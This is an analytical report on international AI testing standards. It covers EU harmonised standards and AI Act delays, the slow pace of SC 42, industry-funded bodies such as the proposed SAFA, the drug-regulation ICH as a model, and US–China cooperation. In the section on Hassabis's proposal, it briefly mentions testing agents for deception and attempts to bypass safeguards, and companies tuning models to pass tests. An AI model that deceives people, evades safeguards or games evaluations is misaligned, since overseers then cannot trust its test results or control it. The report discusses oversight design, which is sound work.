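The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created their own AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Many of the national bodies in JTC 21 also belong to SC 42, and the two share some work. In late 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for standards that the two committees could develop together under the Vienna Agreement, which governs cooperation between ISO and CEN (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). JTC 21 can also adopt a finished ISO/IEC text as a European standard.

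National standards bodies can choose whether to adopt an ISO/IEC standard, but those that belong to CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

Some European standards, called harmonised standards, also have a special legal status. The European Commission requests them to support a law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, following it gives a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

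Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure or test. If there is a harmonised standard, the company can follow its method and keep the records it specifies, instead of devising its own evidence and hoping that the authorities accept it. The standard is voluntary, and companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most will probably follow it because doing so is safer.

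In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. The subjects included risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to speed up the work. They let the committee publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without a final vote, and assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

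That would have been too late for the Act's original timetable, under which the duties for most high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days before that date, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay.

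Europe's experience shows that a late harmonised standard can delay a law for everyone, whereas an outdated voluntary standard mostly harms the people who rely on it. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. This would be faster, but it would give up some of the expert agreement that makes standards attractive to legislators.

JTC 21's standards will do little to settle how to test a frontier model, because the Commission's request concerned high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's code of practice instead.

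### Are formal standards too slow for AI?

At the Singapore plenary, Ng Cher Pong, head of one of the two host agencies, warned that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). SC 42's record suggests the warning was needed.

Part 3 of the testing series is the clearest example. SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a ballot on the proposal, and ISO/IEC registered the project on 10 November, 20 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The project needed a second version of its final draft, which entered the approval stage in February 2026, and ISO (2026) still listed the standard as a draft that August. By then the work had taken more than four years, during which AI had changed substantially.

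Definitions have also been slow. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months in total for an amendment that adds generative AI to its vocabulary, with publication due in October 2026. The European version is due in March 2027, according to ISO/IEC (2025). In April 2023 SC 42 approved a project to write a technical report on benchmarking AI systems. According to ISO/IEC, the report entered the publication stage only in February 2026, even though technical reports contain no requirements and should therefore be easier to agree on.

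Standards bodies have tried several remedies, including the Technical Specification, a less authoritative document for subjects that are still developing. Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8 of the series are all Technical Specifications. A Technical Specification can skip the committee and enquiry stages, so it needs only a 12-week ballot on the proposal and an eight-week ballot on the final text. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it, with no separate limit on votes against.

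Publishing a Technical Specification instead of an International Standard nominally cuts the time for voting and comment from 38 weeks to 20, but four documents from SC 42 show no clear saving overall. Counting from the committee's decision to hold a proposal ballot, its International Standard on assessing the impact of AI systems took 37 months, and the one for organisations that certify AI management took about 33. A Technical Specification on unwanted bias took 36 months, and another on explaining AI decisions took 59. Four documents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the committee may choose Technical Specifications for its more difficult subjects.

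The twenty weeks of balloting are about an eighth of the 36 months that the bias specification took. Without them, the document would still have needed more than two and a half years. Most of the time must therefore go to writing the text, waiting for meetings and answering every comment. If Part 8 takes three years from the start of its proposal ballot, it will appear in spring 2028.

A quicker but less familiar option is the Publicly Available Specification, which SC 42 could use to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, and the document passes with a simple majority of the participating members that vote. In principle, the Network's guidance on automated evaluations could become an ISO/IEC document this way within months. The disadvantage is that a document can pass with weaker support. If all 49 participating members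 voted, 25 could approve a text that the other 24 opposed and might then ignore.

NIST has tried to shorten the drafting, which is the slowest part of the process. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are fairly complete texts that it writes with public comments and then offers to a standards organisation. People can contribute without belonging to a national committee, and the working group starts with more than an outline. AI testing was one of the first topics, and NIST published an outline for it in July 2025. But a zero draft still has to go through the normal stages, and the time saved could be lost if other countries want to rewrite a text that reflects American practice.

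The last remedy is to publish guidance first and turn it into a standard after people have used it. Singapore is doing this with Part 8, which builds on its AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing language-model applications. SC 42 is doing something similar for functional safety, which concerns the systems that keep machinery from hurting people. It approved work on a technical report in 2020 and published the report in 2024, so engineers had something useful after four years. A Technical Specification should follow by about 2028, and perhaps an International Standard after that, so engineers may wait a decade for the full standard.

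AI developers also see a need for work before standards are written. During the plenary week, a panel with speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum discussed how testing projects could inform later standards, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026).

None of these remedies would let a formal committee keep up with weekly model updates. The objection therefore holds for benchmark questions, token limits and prompts, but much less for definitions and reporting rules. ISO/IEC also have a procedure for standards in database form, which might suit a list of approved benchmarks, though somebody would still have to decide quickly which ones to add or remove.

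### Do AI standards have any effect?

Writing a standard is worthwhile only if it changes something, but Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards development increases innovation or trust. The paper, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, was written under an agreement with NIST and published as NIST GCR 26-069. There is little research on the effects of standards, and even less on the effects of those for emerging technologies. Lane suggests this is partly because people often treat finishing a standard as a goal in itself.

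Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, an account of how work on a standard should lead to the desired result. For a testing standard, the theory might be that common instructions make laboratories work more alike, so their results agree better, and buyers and governments then make better decisions. Evaluators can look for evidence at each step. If laboratories use the standard but their results still disagree, the instructions are probably at fault. Better instructions won't help if the results agree but nobody acts on them.

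The evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose a group of laboratories adopts the standard, and the typical gap between their scores falls from 12 points to 6 within a year. Over the same year, the typical gap between laboratories that did not adopt it falls from 12 points to 9, perhaps because everyone started using better software. The standard then accounts for only 3 of the 6 points of improvement.

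Even this comparison could mislead, because the laboratories that adopt a standard first may be the most careful and might have improved faster anyway. Lane therefore recommends looking for groups that differ only because of an outside circumstance, or assigning them at random where possible. But randomised trials can be expensive, and a standard that works in one industry may fail in another.

It is much easier to count certified products, accredited laboratories or regulations that cite a standard. At the Singapore plenary, Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore said that "impact is measured by adoption". Adoption is necessary but not enough, since companies can adopt an undemanding standard. Lane also notes that governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign competitors, in which case wide adoption could be a sign of harm.

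Lane's approach is well established in fields such as development economics, but nobody has applied it to standards. A testing standard would be a good place to try, because evaluators can measure agreement between laboratories more directly than innovation or trust. SC 42 could recruit a fairly large group of volunteer laboratories, give the draft of Part 8 to a randomly chosen half, and let the others test the same model in their usual way. The best time for this trial is before a law refers to the standard, because afterwards nearly all laboratories may be using it.

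## Which experts would write the standards, and could AI companies do it alone?

A testing standard draws on experts from several professions, and many of the people who know the most advanced models best work for the companies that sell them. A working group needs their expertise, but it cannot let their employers decide what counts as a pass.

### The skills a working group needs

The table lists what each kind of expert would contribute, and a mistake that a group without them might make.

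| Expert | Contribution | Likely mistake without them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Test code, prompts, sandboxes and logs | A step that works only on the drafters' own computers |
| Statisticians and measurement scientists | Sample sizes, error bars and trials between laboratories | Treating a 3-point gap on 200 questions as real |
| Cyber and biosecurity specialists | Realistic tasks, and advice on what to keep secret | A test of textbook knowledge that predicts little about real attacks |
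| Developers' safety staff | Knowledge of training data, safeguards and unreleased models | A rule that no developer can carry out |
| Third-party evaluators | Experience of testing several companies' models | A method that needs access only the developer has |
| Standards editors | Requirements clear enough for an inspector to check | "Use adequate prompts", which every laboratory can claim to have done |
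| People who speak for users and affected groups | Knowledge of ordinary uses, languages and overlooked harms | A fraud test based on a payment method that local people never use |

Some subjects need other specialists too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout as in clinical trials. These would need clinicians. The paper describes the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images as comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. A group working on that subject would need child-protection specialists and good editors more than new research.

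A working group could keep a small permanent core of engineers, statisticians and editors and bring in the others topic by topic. This is easier for a new body than for SC 42, which relies mainly on national nominations.

### Who takes part in practice?

The Singapore Consensus gives a fair idea of who joins when the invitation is broad. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 and sets priorities for research, not rules for testing. Contributors took part as individuals. The published list names 120 people, including the steering committee, writers and secretariat, and the table sorts them by affiliation.

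| Type of organisation | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and think tanks | 42 | Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI, FAR.AI |
| Universities and research institutes | 35 | National University of Singapore, Mila, Shanghai AI Lab |
| Companies and their associations | 23 | Anthropic, Alibaba, Resaro, Frontier Model Forum |
| Government bodies | 19 | Singapore's IMDA, UK AI Security Institute, EU AI Office |
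| United Nations | 1 | UN Development Programme |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, counts here as a research institute but also builds models.

Casper and Mindermann say that the contributors came from 13 countries, but the list doesn't give each person's country. Going by where the organisations are headquartered, Singapore and the United States each account for roughly 30 people and China for just over 20, together about 70% of the names. Most of the others came from organisations in Canada, Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the 19 officials worked for the US government.

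Only 11 people, or 9%, worked for large model developers, including two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei. None of the 14 steering committee members worked for a developer, although one, Chris Meserole, was from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. So companies can take part without holding a majority.

Nobody on Singapore's list represents a standards organisation, a trade union or a consumer association, although some contributors have relevant experience. Elham Tabassi, for example, now at the Brookings Institution, was chief AI adviser at NIST. SC 42 does better, at least formally, because it lets consumer and trade-union organisations appoint experts. A group drafting tests could begin with a list like Singapore's, but it would have to add editors and people who represent ordinary users.

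### Who can afford to take part?

The evidence on cost is indirect. Singapore supplied over a quarter of the people on the Consensus list, including ten from its IMDA, which helped organise the meeting. A host has an advantage because its experts need no flights or hotels. In the Network's exercises, Kenya wrote test tasks but did not run any models. A third of SC 42's members come from developing countries, but a member country may not be able to afford to send several experts.

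The largest burden of taking part is probably time. An expert who spends half a day a week on a standard for three years, working 48 weeks a year, gives it 72 days, or almost a third of a working year. A large developer can make this part of somebody's job and learns the rules early. A charity with four employees gives up a noticeable share of its other work to help write a document that its competitors for funding can also use.

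There may also be too few people to hire. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource and notes that they increasingly work in the private sector. It proposes stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules, and scholarships in exchange for public service, to make evaluation a profession rather than a step toward a job at a developer. These measures would take years, but a working group could start sooner by paying public-interest experts for their time as well as their travel.

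### Why the companies' expertise is also a problem

According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI companies today decide which outside evaluators may examine their models, and they grant access under a non-disclosure agreement for one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result may reasonably worry that the company won't invite them back.

Money creates a similar pressure. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, so an agency known for being strict risked losing customers.

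The bias can arise without anyone lying, because the same answers can produce a high or a low score depending on how evaluators count repeated attempts. A company that wanted a dangerous skill to look rare could argue, on respectable technical grounds, for counting a task as solved only if most attempts succeed. A committee of such companies might unanimously choose the wrong rule.

An established company may prefer demanding tests to lenient ones if a smaller rival cannot afford the demanding ones. If a full assessment cost $2 million, it would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% at one that earns $20 million. A group therefore has to guard against tests that are too expensive as well as tests that are too easy.

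Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three jobs that an industry body might combine. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the specifications. Companies could fund the shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations, for example by combining RAND's national security expertise with the Center for Democracy & Technology's knowledge of civil rights. Companies would also promise several years of funding and access together, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

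This division is sound, although the article names no funder for the first job, and companies are already active in it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how the company helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. Such criteria are close to the specifications that Nguyen and colleagues want to keep free of company money.

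### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious plan for an industry-funded body. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because talented staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

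The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model above the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin. All other models, including those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and other serious risks, and for agents they might also cover deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

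Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, so that companies could not tune their models to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and retire those that had become too easy. Once the process had proved effective, passing could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development in an emergency.

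Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Quarterly revision is an advantage over formal standards, which have tended to take SC 42 about three years to produce. The 30-day window is less convincing because it allows time for automated benchmarks and some red teaming, but not for a human uplift study. It also comes too late to catch risks from internal use. The body would need access much earlier for both.

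### The American brokers' regulator as a model

Hassabis's model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members' fees pay for this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

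FINRA is only partly self-regulatory, because the SEC has legal power over it and public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board. Critics still find it too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated complaint that FINRA favours the firms that fund it, and a former enforcement chief's view that some large brokers find paying an occasional fine cheaper than complying.

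Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but did not use the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not a neutral judge, but the finding that FINRA labelled no firms does not depend on SLCG's judgement.

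An AI standards body would also have more room for leniency than FINRA, because its criteria would be vaguer. FINRA can check whether a broker held a licence or recorded a trade, but an AI body would have to judge risks that, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, have no settled science of measurement.

### From a federal body to a private one

The proposal quickly won support. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who endorsed it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

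The companies had a practical reason to want clear rules. In June, the US government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without an established procedure. In July, the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (Claims Journal, 2026).

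That plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

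*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes that report in detail. It adds that the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The table compares the reported plan with Hassabis's earlier proposal.

| Question | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
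|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the body? | The US government | Nobody outside the industry |
| Who tests the models? | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Third parties; the founders have not decided whether SAFA will test too |
| Must developers comply? | Voluntary at first, then a condition for deployment in the US | Enforcement powers not yet described |
| Which models? | All above the thresholds, open or closed | Meta and many open-model developers probably left out of the first round |

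SAFA's four main functions would be to support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. Some members of the working group also want more tests than CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can carry out with its current resources. They have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

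Possible leaders include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a CAISI adviser who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

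The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not announced a launch by early December, and the available details still date from September.

### The case for SAFA, and the objections

The best argument for SAFA is that it could begin soon. The companies have the models, the computing power and many of the engineers, and no government has to pass a law first. Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if SAFA never ran a test, because testers at one company could learn from another's near-misses. Qualifications for auditors could also help other bodies. Kahn concludes that a body like FINRA might not be the best model but could be the most that the current US administration would accept.

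However, that conclusion concerned a body with a federal supervisor. In July one could argue that foreign and reluctant developers would eventually have to take part to get access to the American market, much as many countries' regulators rely on American decisions about medicines. A private SAFA cannot grant or refuse market access, so a member it expelled could still release its model.

Experience with voluntary promises is discouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that leading companies had weakened key commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades reflect the institute's own criteria, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations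 and varied work with external testers. Still, companies that set shared standards alone could vote to weaken them when competition increases, as they can with their own promises.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who served on the Singapore Consensus steering committee, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules. But he wanted independent audits of whether companies met them, and a precise plan for making them compulsory. SAFA may provide the audits, since it intends to certify auditors, but nothing reported so far includes such a plan.

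Makers of open models have a different complaint. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, because its founders would write the benchmarks that determine which of their competitors need an assessment. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has its own interest, but the complaint is still reasonable.

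Leaving open models out would not solve this, because nobody can recall them after release. It would be better to give open-model developers a vote on the thresholds and to publish the cost of an assessment. Hassabis's plan for open-source representatives on the board might have given them that vote. SAFA could also charge in proportion to revenue.

Other countries would have little reason to trust the results. Nguyen and colleagues doubted that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept even a federally supervised American body as the arbiter of international standards, and recommended reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. A body without government backing would be even harder to accept. Nguyen and colleagues also warned that anyone with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies, so SAFA would need security comparable to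 the companies' own.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has achieved

SAFA's three planners already belong to the same AI safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. It has given developers a place to compare methods, and its staff also take part in wider work such as the Singapore Consensus.

This work is useful but not binding. Two years after the Forum began, companies were still setting their own capability thresholds, and the Forum does not certify auditors or judge models. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to build something with more power to act, which suggests that its planners see the same limitation.

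A sceptic who had worked with the Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA could answer this criticism quickly by publishing one requirement that at least one of its founders does not already meet, with a deadline for compliance.

### How drug regulators and companies write rules together

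The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is a more encouraging example. Since 1990 it has brought drug regulators and manufacturers together to agree on the evidence that a new medicine needs. Before that, a company might have to repeat similar studies for different countries. The founders were the regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States and one industry association from each region. Canada and Switzerland joined later, according to *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a course page from EUPATI, a European organisation that trains patients.

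A new guideline starts with a concept paper, which ICH's management committee must endorse. It then goes through five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An expert working group drafts a technical document | All the group's experts, from regulators and industry |
| 2 | The ICH assembly confirms the scientific consensus, then regulators adopt a draft guideline | The assembly, then regulators only |
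| 3 | Regulators invite public comments and the working group discusses them | The working group, led by a regulator |
| 4 | Members adopt the final guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Each regulator, under its own country's procedures |

Industry therefore has a lot of influence early in the process but cannot vote at the end. According to EUPATI, even the rapporteur, who leads the drafting, may come from a company association during step 1. Industry delegates still join the discussion of comments in step 3. ISPE's *ICH Quality Guidelines Present Initiatives* explains that companies outside ICH can also comment, usually through an association. Regulatory members must implement the resulting guideline. Any later substantive change needs approval from all parties, according to a manual from the FDA, the American drug regulator. This requirement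 makes the guidelines stable but would suit an AI benchmark badly.

ICH's best-known product is the Common Technical Document, a standard format for drug applications that its members agreed on in 2000. It has five modules. The first contains forms and other material specific to each region. The second summarises the evidence, the third covers the drug's quality and manufacture, the fourth covers laboratory and animal studies, and the fifth covers trials in people. A company can therefore prepare most of an application once and submit it in several regions. Each regulator still makes its own decision, so two regulators may disagree about the same application.

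An AI group could copy this before agreeing on any particular test. A common file might contain a summary, a description of the model and its safeguards, the test methods, the complete results and a record of incidents, with a separate module for each country's legal requirements. Developers would save work, and governments could compare models more easily even while disagreeing about acceptable risk.

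ICH's division of power would be harder to copy. Drug regulators had experienced staff and could refuse to approve a medicine long before ICH existed, so companies had to care what they thought. Most members of the AI Network can neither block a model nor demand to see one. If they held the final vote on a testing standard, they could stop developers from weakening the text, but they could not make anyone use it. That would still be a considerable improvement on SAFA, where, as far as anyone has reported, the companies would both write and approve the standards.

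ICH was also exclusive for its first 25 years, when a few wealthy regions wrote guidelines that many other countries used. *ICH announces organisational changes* reported that it became an association under Swiss law in October 2015 and invited regulators from around the world to join. China's regulator joined in 2017. By 2018 ICH had 16 members and 27 observers, according to RAPS's *ICH advances guidance, adds new members*. By November 2025, when Nigeria and South Africa became members, it had 25 members and 41 observers.

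New regulators must implement at least three basic guidelines before they get a full seat, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials, according to SBE News (2025). This gives members practical experience of the guidelines before they vote on new ones, but latecomers must accept texts they did not help write. An AI group that began with a few rich countries would later face the same choice about how to admit new members, and could avoid some of the resentment among latecomers by including countries such as Kenya and India in the first round of drafting.

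## Which countries would join, and could the United States and China work in one group?

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in SC 42, so the two countries can work in one group. Their governments have agreed on much less. In 2026 they promised to discuss AI risks and warn each other about serious incidents, but they have published no commitment to common tests. A new working group would have to decide whether to start without China, make the two countries its core members, or open membership to all countries.

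### Who belongs to the existing groups

| Body | United States | China | EU and UK | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Member | Not a member | Both are members | Kenya |
| SC 42 | Member | Member | The UK and many EU countries, through national standards bodies | About a third of the members |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founder | No major country | The main audience; Pakistan is a founding member |
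| US–China AI dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | Outside | Outside |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Can attend | Can attend | Can attend | Can attend |

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China presents the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the Asia Society, an American non-profit, reports that President Xi Jinping had promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, with Shanghai as the planned headquarters.

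The organisation is mainly about access to AI, so it does not yet compete with the Network. That could change if its members adopted Chinese test methods. A company selling the same model in Pakistan and Japan might then need two sets of test results for the same danger.

### Three ways to choose the members

| Design | Expertise | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
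| A small group of states that can test models | High | Months for a guidance document | Weak among countries left out | Good for American companies; Chinese ones only through open-weight models |
| A group built around the United States and China | High, but the testers have little authority | Depends on relations between the two | Weak outside the two countries | Nearly complete |
| An open body under the UN or a similar organisation | Uneven | Probably years | Highest | Complete on paper, but the United States may refuse to cooperate |

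A small group would resemble the Network, whose members finished their first guidance document about seven months after the San Diego meeting. Most members had run tests themselves. The group could examine some Chinese models without China's help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, because anyone can download an open-weight model. It could not do this with models whose parameters a Chinese company kept private.

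Consensus is harder to reach in large groups. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, and one refusal blocks it. Ten countries would all accept about 60% of the time, 29 countries about 23% of the time, and the UN's 193 members about once in 20,000 attempts. These figures are much too low for large groups, because negotiators rewrite a draft until most objections disappear. Still, they help explain why SC 42 decides by vote and gives no country a veto. A group of two would not necessarily agree more easily. If the United States and China each independently had a 50% chance of accepting a draft, both would accept it only 25% of the time.

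An open body can better claim to represent the people its standards affect. Governments will find it easier to defend a standard at home if they had a vote on it, and experts from many countries would notice more of the problems with language and local law that came up in the Network's exercises. But few countries can test a frontier model, so a small number of delegations would probably still write most of the text.

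A small group therefore seems the best place to write the first version of a test method. It could publish its drafts so that laboratories in China and elsewhere could try the method without joining, and then send the text to SC 42, where China and many developing countries can vote. A two-country group makes more sense for incident warnings, which need only two governments that respond to each other, than for a test method, which is useful only if many laboratories follow it.

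### The United States: no global control, but some technical work

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Later that week, just before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" In November he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

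His officials have been more flexible. Roytburg points out that the administration was proposing a formal channel with China in the same week as the UN speech. The United States also remains in the Network. It would probably refuse to join a body that could restrict American models, but it might well join one that only wrote testing methods, especially if much of the text came from American drafts.

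The US delegate to such a group would probably come from the government's testing centre, CAISSI, which was called CAISI until 2026. The Asia Society considers it the US government's largest source of expertise on testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre can recommend changes but cannot license a model or stop its release.

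CAISI's position is also politically insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing evaluations, although its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. Under an executive order of 2 June, national security agencies lead work on a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, in coordination with the centre. A CAISI delegate could therefore explain how to run a test without being able to promise that the United States would act on the result.

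### China: cooperation, with conditions

Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. The Asia Society expects China to steer AI governance towards the UN and organisations that China leads. A small group that China did not help found would not fit that approach. SC 42 would fit better because Chinese experts have taken part from the start.

A post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions before the September talks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The post said the two sides should first separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. It said the United States should also show that any rules would bind its own companies, starting with third-party audits and an investigation of firms such as Anthropic. The Center, a liberal American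 think tank, thinks the second condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the United States has already restricted the release of some American models but not Chinese ones, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

American limits on chip exports are a larger obstacle. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported dialogue but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. A testing group could not settle this dispute and would achieve little if its meetings kept returning to it.

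The two countries may also use the same word for different things. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that "controllable" can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's technology from foreigners. A testing standard would have to define the word concretely enough to exclude one of these meanings. For example, it could define control as the operator's ability to stop an agent within ten seconds, regardless of who made the chips.

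### The EU, the UK and developing countries

The EU and the UK both belong to the Network and have good reasons to prefer it to a private agreement between the United States and China, which would leave them both out. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it needs methods that developers will accept as fair. The UK has no comparable power, but it coordinates the Network, and its prime minister has promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems.

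Many poorer countries worry instead about being denied technology. At a UN Security Council meeting in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. Pakistan does not oppose safety as such, and its foreign minister told the same meeting that keeping human judgement and control was the top priority.

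A testing standard could unintentionally restrict access to technology. Suppose a government allowed hospitals to use only models that an accredited laboratory had tested, and the nearest laboratory was abroad and charged $200,000. A local company that had adapted a free model to Urdu might give up, while a large American company could easily pay the fee. Rules that discouraged open-weight models would have a similar effect, because these are often the only advanced models that a university or small company can run on its own computers.

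A working group could reduce these problems by publishing cheap versions of its tests, helping to set up regional laboratories and stating that its results are not meant for deciding export licences. Governments could ignore that statement, so Pakistan's concern would not disappear. But developing countries' views differ. Kenya, for example, has belonged to the Network since it began.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

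The two governments had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society says this was mainly because general diplomats ran them without institutions that had the technical capacity to assess frontier models or the authority to act.

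Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. At first only China announced this as a formal result of the summit.

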